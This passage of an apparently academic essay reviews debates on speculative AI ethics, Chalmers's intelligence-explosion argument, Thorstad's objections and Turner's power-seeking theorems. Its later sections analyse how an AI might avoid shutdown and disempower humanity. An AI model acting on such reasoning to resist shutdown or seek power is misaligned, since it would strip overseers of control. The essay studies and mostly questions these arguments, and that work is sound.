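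Much work on AI risk resembles the Dutch case because the researchers want to know whether the "if" will come true and how to prevent it. But the evidence is weaker for AI. Climate scientists have a physical model that links emissions to warming, whereas nobody has a comparable model that links more capable AI to a loss of human control.

Nordmann also says that one can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by whether it is used to justify research that someone is funding now. This test would have excluded most talk of superintelligence in 2007, but it would not today, because leading AI companies raise money by promising to build systems that match or surpass people. By Nordmann's standard, ethicists should examine that promise, though he would want them to first ask how credible it is and why anyone should accept it.

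### Is speculation the problem?

Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that speculation is a red herring. She was probably a colleague of Bostrom's at the time, since an undated Lifeboat Foundation biography, *Dr. Rebecca Roache*, lists her as a research fellow at FHI working on human enhancement and new technology. She argued that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientists would have to work without ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would be off limits. She thought ethicists should choose problems more by whether working on them is the best way to bring about what is most valuable than by whether they are current or likely. She didn't think Nordmann's complaints about exaggerated likelihood and unintelligible questions could make a compelling case by themselves, and she doubted that ethicists were asking unintelligible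 questions at all.

Roache is right that the most probable problem isn't always the most important. A serious problem with a one in ten chance of arising can deserve more work than a trivial one that is certain. But this comparison requires a probability, and Nordmann's complaint was that speculative ethicists often don't have one. To follow Roache's advice, people need at least a rough idea of how likely each problem is and how much good early work on it would do. They also need some way to limit the weight they give to enormous imagined losses, which could otherwise outweigh everything else at any probability above zero.

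In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Arie Rip, a science and technology policy researcher at the University of Twente, tried to show that early speculation does serious harm. They looked back at a 2003 warning that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Six years later they found a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers, and thought that most of this work looked too far ahead. They accepted that philosophers have always used hypothetical cases and have to use them. But they worried that readers would mistake a hypothetical development for an actual one, and that the mere presence of ethicists would make the technology seem more powerful and promising.

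Nordmann and Rip also explained why some of the scenarios were weak. A device that reads thoughts would require better sensors and also progress in linguistics, psychology and neurophysiology, which usually advance much more slowly. The brain would also adapt to an implant in ways nobody could predict. They therefore wanted "reality checks" on promises about technology, but noted that nobody had much incentive to provide them. In an unpublished article described in Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann similarly proposed that scientists should say publicly which physically possible technologies are also technically feasible.

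A reality check is useful whether or not one shares Nordmann's dislike of speculation, and it would supply some of the information that Roache's standard requires. But it takes time, and Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, argues that ethicists do their most useful work in advance, so that policy doesn't lag behind the technology. If they wait until engineers are sure that something is feasible, it may be too late to change much.

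In 2010 the philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald suggested replacing speculative nanoethics with what he called an explorative philosophy of nanotechnology. In a later chapter, he explains that ethical judgements about technology depend on assumptions about the future, so philosophers must also ask what anyone knows about those assumptions. On this view, a philosopher exploring superintelligence could clarify what the word means and what would have to be true for such a system to be dangerous, without yet telling governments what to do. Bostrom's definitions and distinctions can then be valuable even if his forecasts are wrong. But a government deciding whether to regulate AI this year can't wait for the exploration to finish, and needs a way to sort the possibilities it already faces.

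### Hansson's symmetry tests

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a method for doing this in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005). He starts from decision theory's distinction between risk and uncertainty. People decide under risk if they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and under uncertainty if they don't know the probabilities well enough. With a new technology they often face what Hansson calls great uncertainty, where they may not even know what their options are or what could result from them. Engineers can calculate the chance that a familiar kind of bomb will explode by accident, but they can't do the same for a device that exists only as a description of what it would do.

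In such cases, people tend to fall back on mere-possibility arguments, as Hansson calls them. The negative version has this form:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.

Conclusion: people should not do A.

The positive version recommends an action because it can lead to something good. Hansson doesn't think all arguments from mere possibility are bad. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and prepares to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should still put it down. He loses nothing by doing so, and no comparable benefit could come from pulling the trigger.

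Most decisions about technology aren't like this. Someone might want to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ because the devices could turn out to be toxic after years of use, but they could also cure diseases that current treatments can't. The underlying problem is that anyone can invent as many of these arguments as they like. Nearly every action could start a quarrel that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson warns that people may consider only the possibilities that somebody has happened to mention, or pick only those that support what they already believe. He designed two tests to counter both mistakes.

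The test of alternative effects challenges an argument against an action by looking for a good outcome that the same action could have. If that outcome is at least as plausible as the feared one, and at least as important to achieve as the feared one is to avoid, the argument fails. Hansson considers the fear that armies will attack people with flying robots the size of insects. The same robots could gather intelligence, and if reliable intelligence on both sides makes war less likely, they could help to keep the peace. An opponent might reply that terrorists could use the robots too, and a supporter might answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves this dispute open. The test is useful because it makes both sides state their assumptions.

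The test of alternative causes is to ask whether something equally bad could happen without A. Some critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. Hansson points out that any useful technology might do this, including whatever would get the money instead, so the fear is no special reason to oppose nanotechnology. He treats hopes the same way. Nanotechnology could make it cheap to remove salt from seawater, but so could biotechnology. Without an outline of how either would do it, this hope is a reason to support research in general rather than one field.

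Both tests have limits. Hansson concedes in a note that if the opposing considerations are equally strong, it follows only that the original argument fails, and people still don't know whether to do A. The tests are also meant only for cases in which nobody has better information. A smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill him might answer that he has read the same about eggs and milk in the newspapers. His friend can reply that about half of smokers die early because of smoking, and then she is no longer arguing from a mere possibility. Defenders of an argument about AI should do the same wherever they have the evidence.

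Hansson also lists signs that an uncertain danger is serious enough to deserve closer study: it is new, it has no limits in space or time, and it would disturb a complex system now in balance. In 2011 he made the two tests part of a longer procedure, which includes having scientists refute or sharpen the arguments and asking which decision people could still defend in retrospect.

### Floridi's charge

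In spring 2015, Luciano Floridi, then a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, applied several of these complaints to superintelligence in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*. He agreed that humanity would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but added that it would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. He also agreed that a superintelligence could develop, but called this "a mere logical possibility". In his example, "I could be sick tomorrow" describes something likely when the speaker already feels unwell, whereas "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being" describes something that is possible only in the sense that it involves no contradiction.

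Floridi was equally unimpressed by the growth of computing power. He borrowed a joke from *The Economist*, which had extrapolated from the average weight of American turkeys in 1929 and 2014 that turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and bigger than the planet within 6,000. Growth that looks exponential at first often levels off. He concluded that real artificial intelligence was "utterly implausible", because scientists had no idea how to begin engineering it, and that worrying about superintelligence was laughable. He promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if any program won the gold medal in the Loebner Prize before 16 July 2018. The prize was an annual contest based on Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human.

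Floridi was right to reject bare conditionals, and some of his opponents made the mistake he described. A 2016 reply in The Next Web objected that what hasn't happened yet may still happen, and treated the rest as common sense given Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But Floridi left out physical possibility. Human brains show that matter can be organised to produce general intelligence, and nothing in known physics suggests that they have reached the upper limit. There is no similar evidence that the Four Horsemen are possible. Floridi also concluded that something wasn't worth worrying about because scientists didn't know how to build it, which follows only if they are likely to remain ignorant for a long time.

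No program had won the gold medal when the deadline passed, so Floridi avoided the aubergine. But his claim that developers don't know how to begin is no longer accurate. Companies have since released general-purpose language models that can hold conversations, write software and solve hard mathematical problems. Developers train large models on data and feedback, and this method has produced more capable systems year after year. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and the growth in these systems' abilities may yet level off, as Floridi expected.

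In a later paper, *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi describes AI as successful agency without intelligence, and still considers the scenarios distracting at best and irresponsible at worst. Separating agency from intelligence may help us understand what the machines are, but it offers little reassurance about what they could do. Floridi wrote in 2015 that machines were outperforming people at more and more tasks while being no cleverer than a toaster. If a system can outperform people at strategy and persuasion, people may lose control of it whether or not it understands anything.

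### Testing one argument about AI

Suppose that someone argues as follows:

1. Building a superintelligent AI system can lead to people permanently losing control of their future.
2. People should not let that happen.

Conclusion: nobody should build such a system.

People would lose control only if somebody built the system, its goals conflicted with theirs, and they couldn't stop it. The word "can" leaves all three conditions unstated, and the conclusion is about what to do now, so the argument foreshortens the conditional in the way Nordmann criticizes. Its defenders can repair it as the Dutch forecast suggests, by finding out whether present methods of building AI make each condition likely. Some researchers already look for signs of bad goals in existing systems. Whether Nordmann's charge of wasted attention holds then depends on what they find and on what else they could be doing. His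 charge of unintelligibility has little force here, because people can judge the loss of control by the values they have today.

Hansson's test of alternative effects is a stronger objection. A superintelligent system could also save humanity from another catastrophe, such as an engineered plague, which is close to what Bostrom hoped in 2003. If we know only that both outcomes are possible, neither is more plausible than the other, and saving humanity is at least as important as not losing control, so the argument fails as it stands.

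Its defenders can try to break the symmetry by arguing that a system with almost any goal would have reason to seek power, but would protect people only if its makers had given it the right goal. They might also say that people can still build the system after a delay, but can't undo a permanent loss of control. Both replies go beyond mere possibility, and both can be challenged. The first depends on how AI systems come to have goals and how strongly they pursue them. Against the second, an opponent could say that the plague might arrive during the delay.

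The test of alternative causes gives different results depending on who is deciding. Humanity as a whole can avoid losing control to an AI system by not building it, although it could still lose control of its future in other ways, for example to a permanent dictatorship. But if a single company's rivals will build the system anyway, people could lose control whether or not that company takes part, so the argument gives it much less reason to stop. The company would have more reason if it expected its rivals to follow its example, or if it was so far ahead that stopping would delay the system. The argument therefore supports an agreement among all developers better than it supports restraint by one of them.

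The argument fails these tests, but it is still stronger than the claim that any quarrel could end in war. Superintelligence would be new, its effects might have no limit in space or time, and it could upset the political and economic systems on which people depend, so it shows all of Hansson's signs of a danger that deserves closer study. How much people should do before they have better evidence depends largely on what they would have to give up. Paying some researchers to investigate is a little like putting down the pistol, since little is lost if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A permanent ban would mean giving up whatever cures and protection such systems might provide, so its supporters would have to show that disaster is likely enough to justify that loss.

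## Chalmers's numbered argument for an intelligence explosion

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to show that superintelligent machines are more than a possibility. He started from a paragraph published in 1965 by the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that this machine could design a better one and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Chalmers turned the paragraph into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

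He defines three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. With his timescales filled in, the argument runs:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI within centuries.
2. Absent defeaters, AI+ will follow AI within decades.
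3. Absent defeaters, AI++ will follow AI+ within decades.

Conclusion: absent defeaters, there will be AI++ within centuries.

The argument is valid because each premise starts where the one before it ends. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present it in a talk. In a post published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, he complained that Chalmers refused to define any of the three levels of intelligence. The paper does define them, but only by comparison with humans and mice, which assumes that one scale of intelligence fits all three.

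A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a law against building AI, and a lack of interest. Chalmers doesn't count everything that could prevent AI++ as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be nearly trivial. If better machines are too hard to design, for example, that makes one of the premises false but doesn't count as a defeater. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could be classified either way.

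As Prinz (2013) points out, the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters, and the argument includes no estimate of that. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational: people or machines might choose not to take the next step. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might prevent the creation of AI, they agreed that it wouldn't, because a foreign power might then create it first.

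### The first two premises

One of Chalmers's two arguments for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as a person. Some philosophers object that a simulation would have no real understanding or consciousness. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour.

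The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Their existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. In a 2012 reply, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers accepted that this and other worries raised enough doubt to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

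Chalmers's second premise relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't extendible either, because a more accurate simulation of a brain isn't more intelligent. Chalmers lists machine learning, the method behind today's leading systems, among the methods that probably are extendible. The premise would be false if human intelligence were at or near the maximum, which he finds implausible.

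### When better machines aren't enough

Chalmers supports the third premise by mathematical induction, which proves a claim for every whole number by proving it for the first and showing that each case leads to the next. He calls the first AI+ system AI<sub>1</sub> and its maker AI<sub>0</sub>, and uses δ for the difference in intelligence between them. A system counts as the next in the series only if the previous one created it and it is more intelligent by at least δ. If every system in the series creates a successor, enough steps of this size will lead to AI++.

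The argument is valid, so the dispute is about whether every system would have a successor. Chalmers thinks every system would, because of his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, it should be able to design something 10 percent more intelligent than anything its maker could design.

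Suppose the best human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence and their first AI+ scores 110. The table shows how later generations score if the gain halves with each generation, if it is 10 percent divided by the generation number, and if it stays at 10 percent.

| Generation | Gain halves | Gain is 10% ÷ generation | Gain stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
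| 2 | 115.5 | 115.5 | 121.0 |
| 3 | 118.4 | 119.4 | 133.1 |
| 10 | 121.3 | 133.0 | 259.4 |
| 50 | 121.4 | 155.6 | 11,739 |

If the gain halves with each generation, the machines keep improving forever, but none ever scores more than about 121.4. The gains of 10, 5, 2.5 percent and so on add up to 20 percent, so compounding them can't multiply the starting score by more than e<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.22.

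If each generation's gain is 10 percent divided by the generation number, the machines' scores have no upper limit. But reaching a hundred times the human score, which Chalmers uses as an example of superintelligence, would take about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> generations, or nearly two trillion years at one generation a second. With a constant gain of 10 percent, it would take only 49 generations. So an intelligence explosion requires that machines can always improve on themselves, that there is no upper limit, and that the gains don't shrink too quickly.

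Chalmers considered the halving case and called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his conclusion. He replied mainly that small differences in design ability can have large effects. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. He added that even if intelligence stopped growing, speed might make up for some of the shortfall. In 2012 he imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, and guessed that it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

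The percentages also depend on the scale. If successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8, each score is double the last. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the proportional gains shrink. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, so the measure has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

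Chalmers also offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first, such as scientific reasoning. This version avoids having to define general intelligence, but its defenders have to show that the two abilities rise together.

### The 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers's paper. By his count, about seven rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion outright, and only three of those examined his premises in detail.

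The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit, as in the halving example. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of the series. In that example the second machine is only 5 percent better than the first, so it doesn't qualify as AI<sub>2</sub> and the series stops. This reply defends the argument's validity but doesn't show that the premise is true. McDermott could still doubt that machines will keep producing successors that qualify, and Chalmers admitted he had no knockdown argument that they would.

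Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, tried to refute the argument with the theory of computation. He argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes things no ordinary computer can, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Chalmers answered that AI++ needn't belong to a higher class of computer. If human minds are computational, then a mouse and Einstein are in the same class, and other systems in that class may be far more intelligent than Einstein. If human minds aren't computational, then nature contains processes that go beyond ordinary computation, and engineers might learn to use them.

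Daniel Dennett argued that any human measure of intelligence will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, and that Dennett had given no reason to deny any premise of his argument. Chalmers is right, but Dennett's complaint still matters for the proportionality thesis, which requires comparing percentages of intelligence across machines that may be very unlike people.

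Dennett and McDermott also thought other topics were more urgent, such as dependence on the internet and environmental catastrophe. Chalmers answered that if there is even a 1 percent chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would still leave millions to think about the environment.

A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley suggested a parody of Good's reasoning. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, which nobody expects. Chalmers suggested that the limited capacity of pupils' brains would lead to diminishing returns, and that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better. The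 parody shows that Good's wording proves nothing without facts about the activity. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it.

### Thorstad's five objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He rejects the hypothesis that self-improving systems will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

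Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. He thinks sustained growth of this kind is so unusual that claims of it need unusually strong evidence. Like Floridi, he warns that rapid growth often levels off. A 1960 model of world population implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. This objection is stronger against Bostrom, who thought the change would probably take between minutes and years, than against Chalmers, who allowed decades for each step. By Thorstad's own arithmetic, intelligence would grow a thousandfold in twenty years if it doubled every two years, but the same growth would take almost 350 years at 2 percent a year.

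Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more people and money into the work. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't solve this, because the easy discoveries would still be gone. But machines could also add to the research effort, so the outcome depends on whether that effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

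Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. Building chip factories and power stations might be the slow part. This limit lasts only as long as the slow part stays slow, so bottlenecks are a better reason to expect a delay than a permanent halt.

Physics also limits how far hardware can improve. The smallest transistors in 2019 were only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together produces heat that is hard to remove. Chalmers had already accepted that physical law would eventually stop growth in intelligence, but he saw little reason to think that human brains were near the limit. Thorstad's examples show that one route to better hardware is closing, but not that every route will close before AI++.

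The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Whether the gains are linear again depends on the scale. In chess, each additional 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad could fairly answer that Chalmers has to choose a scale and show that the proportionality thesis holds on it.

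Thorstad's most damaging criticism concerns Chalmers's example of Turing. The example comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many generations. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. In addition, the machines Turing designed couldn't design anything themselves.

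He makes a similar complaint about Bostrom, who calculated the rate at which a system's intelligence grows by dividing the design effort put into it by the difficulty of improving it. Suppose that a system of intelligence *I* does its own design work, so that effort is proportional to *I*. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty falls in proportion to 1/*I*, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to *I*<sup>2</sup> and becomes infinite in a finite time. If the difficulty rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows only linearly. Bostrom supported the second case by assuming that computers had kept doubling in capacity under roughly constant effort, but the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity contradicts that assumption.

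Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion, not that one is impossible. If he is right, it becomes harder to argue that a single AI system would gain overwhelming power before anyone could react. Other arguments for AI risk, including Carlsmith's, don't assume an explosion. Even a proof that AI++ is coming wouldn't show whether it would seek power.

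### Does AI now speed up AI research?

When Chalmers and Thorstad wrote, they had to rely on Turing and the history of other technologies to guess whether the proportionality thesis was true. Researchers can now study AI systems that help to build their successors, and the findings bear mainly on the third premise. Present systems aren't AI+, but Chalmers allowed that self-improvement could in principle begin below the human level.

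Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the process using algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can get the same performance from half the computing power. They ask how much the pace of discovery rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent, with the number of researchers and chips held fixed. The answer combines two effects: past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find still better algorithms.

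If the pace of discovery rises by more than 1 percent, the growth rate itself increases, and AI progress accelerates without outside help. If it rises by exactly 1 percent, efficiency grows exponentially. If it rises by less, the growth rate falls, but progress needn't stop. For example, if the pace rises by half a percent, efficiency eventually grows with the square of time, so it increases without limit but takes longer and longer to double. A rise of less than 1 percent is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that AI++ will arrive soon than to doubt that it will arrive at all.

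Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI models' capabilities. Because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, they take the return to research to be about 1. Each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index, so self-sustaining acceleration requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15 percent (1 ÷ 6.5). Based on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That gives a total effect of roughly 0.6, but acceleration requires more than 1.

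Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and small changes would reverse the result. One estimate they list has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which AI has already passed. The productivity figures are also weak because they rely on people's own judgement. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the developer Anthropic reported a figure of about 4 for one of its models. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

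There are also signs of Thorstad's bottlenecks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models now write code faster than people can check it, so human review has become the bottleneck. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to level off because it has seen no flattening so far. That is weak evidence, since world population showed no flattening in 1960 either, before its growth slowed.

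Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a real acceleration could be narrow. AI might rapidly improve at optimising algorithms, where a computer can easily check the results, without improving much at work that is harder to check. Or it might improve only some of the algorithms that go into a model. A program that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only double in speed, and after that the parts that AI can't improve will limit further progress. In Chalmers's terms, programming ability might explode while the abilities that would make a machine superintelligent lag behind.

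## From "power is useful" to "AI will seek power"

Even a superintelligent system would leave people in charge of their future unless something led it to take over. Philosophers who expect it to do so usually appeal to instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro defended a version of the idea in 2008, but most discussions start from Bostrom's 2012 statement that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Later writers treat most of these as forms of power. Survival is the easiest to explain. In Russell's example, a robot whose goal is to fetch the coffee has a reason to stay alive, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

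### Three claims in one sentence

Bostrom's sentence moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad separates these two claims and adds a third, which the case for AI risk needs:

1. Goal Realization: several things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
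3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe.

An agent can find something useful, and even pursue it, without pursuing it no matter how much it harms others. Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he pursues it to some extent, hoping to get his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives an example that doesn't involve morality. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take time he would rather spend on other things and he would probably fail.

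These examples show that Bostrom's inference is invalid as it stands, but not that an AI system would hold back as Thorstad does. If the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't assume either that an intelligent system has scruples or that it lacks them. Anyone who argues that a system will seek power because power is useful has to say something about the system's other goals.

### Turner's theorem

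Some researchers have tried to settle the matter with a proof. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2021. It uses a standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The world has a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns each state a reward. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy earns at least as much reward as any other.

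Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure how much of it an agent has in a state *s* like this:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there and can't change it, and averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

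The paper's main example is a world of eight states. The agent starts in a hallway, where it can shut down permanently or enter a left or a right room and never come back. Each room has an entrance and two other spots. In the right room, the agent can settle at either spot. In the left room, it can settle at the lower spot but can be at the upper one at most every other step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A spot in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. For a very patient agent, the lower spot in the left room has a power of about 0.58.

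Now suppose that only one state carries a reward and that the agent maximises its long-run average reward. The agent does best to shut down if the reward is in the shutdown state, and to stay on if the reward is at any of the four spots inside the rooms. If the reward is in the hallway or at an entrance, the agent passes it at most once, so the long-run average is the same whatever the agent does. Four placements therefore favour staying on, one favours shutting down, and three make no difference.

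Most ways of assigning rewards also favour staying on when the rewards are more varied. Thorstad gives shutdown a reward of 3, the two spots on the left 2 each, the two on the right 1 each, and the other three states 0. An agent with these rewards would shut down. But the same eight numbers can be distributed among the states in 1,680 ways. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, 1,210 of them favour staying on, 321 favour shutting down, and 149 are ties.

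Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Suppose that, after some relabelling of states, everything the agent could do in one region is only part of what it could do in another. Then, under certain conditions on how the regions connect, at least as many reassignments of the rewards favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour the larger region. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so most reward functions tend to favour avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying away from the ghosts, although most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

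The result isn't true by definition. In another of the paper's examples, one route reaches every place that a second route reaches, plus one more, so it gives the agent more power (3/4 compared with 2/3). But the first route takes longer to reach the places they share, so with random rewards it is the best choice only when the extra place is the best destination, which happens a third of the time.

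Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Trained systems rarely behave optimally, and they usually see only part of their surroundings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It covers any agent whose decisions depend on the expected utility of outcomes, and many other decision procedures that people could redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts from this work that, to the extent that trained systems optimise the reward they were trained on, they will tend to seek power for most settings of that reward.

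### Three objections to the theorem

Thorstad calls his first objection premise shifting. The theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the case for AI risk needs a claim about disempowering humanity. Shutdown avoidance normally enters that case later, to answer the objection that people could switch off a system that was trying to take over. Turner and colleagues suggest that patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but call this a conjecture. Seeking power in their sense is also compatible with good aims, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would try to put itself in a better position to save them.

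The objection works against the theorem on its own, but a defender can add premises. If people will keep trying to switch a system off, and it cares enough about staying on, it has a reason to deprive them of the means to do so. Thorstad accepts that the argument would go through if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown. However, a system might find it easier to be so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. Whether that is easier than disempowering people depends on the system's abilities and on how people treat it, and the theorem doesn't cover either.

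His next objection is based on what he calls threat durability, the idea that a danger is serious only if people can't easily remove it. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move around freely but which it can never leave. There it only does something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and there is a single reward, 100 of the reward's possible placements favour going to Dreamland and only four favour entering a room. The reasoning that made shutdown look unlikely now implies that the agent will tend to go to Dreamland.

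Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two bad choices. They can accept the conclusion, in which case the danger has an easy solution. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, which also undermines the original argument from counting.

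Dreamland isn't convincing as engineering, because a system that has already learned to want something in the outside world won't want it less if it is given somewhere to count sheep. But this reply relies on an assumption about what the system wants, and the theorem was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. The count went from four to one against shutdown to twenty-five to one in favour of something equally harmless only because someone described inactivity as a hundred states instead of one, and the mathematics doesn't determine which description to use.

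The last objection is motivational inertness. An agent acts on the rewards it has, and its behaviour doesn't change because shuffling them would have produced a different agent. Presumably the worry is that the agent could easily have ended up with the shuffled rewards. Thorstad replies with an example in which he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to shuffle the numbers, most of which favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

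This objection is the most damaging of the three, because it breaks the connection between counting reward functions and estimating probabilities. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it, noting that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The extension by Turner and Tadepalli doesn't help, since it also counts settings without estimating how likely anyone is to choose them. Still, we find the example reassuring because we know a lot about how people turn out. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent systems, so the objection removes one reason to expect bad goals without giving a reason to expect good ones.

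In an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also complained that the theorems ignore the designers. He says the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgement. Defenders could answer that judgement may not be enough if the right reward function is hard to find, but he points out that they would have to argue for this separately.

### Gallow's random desires

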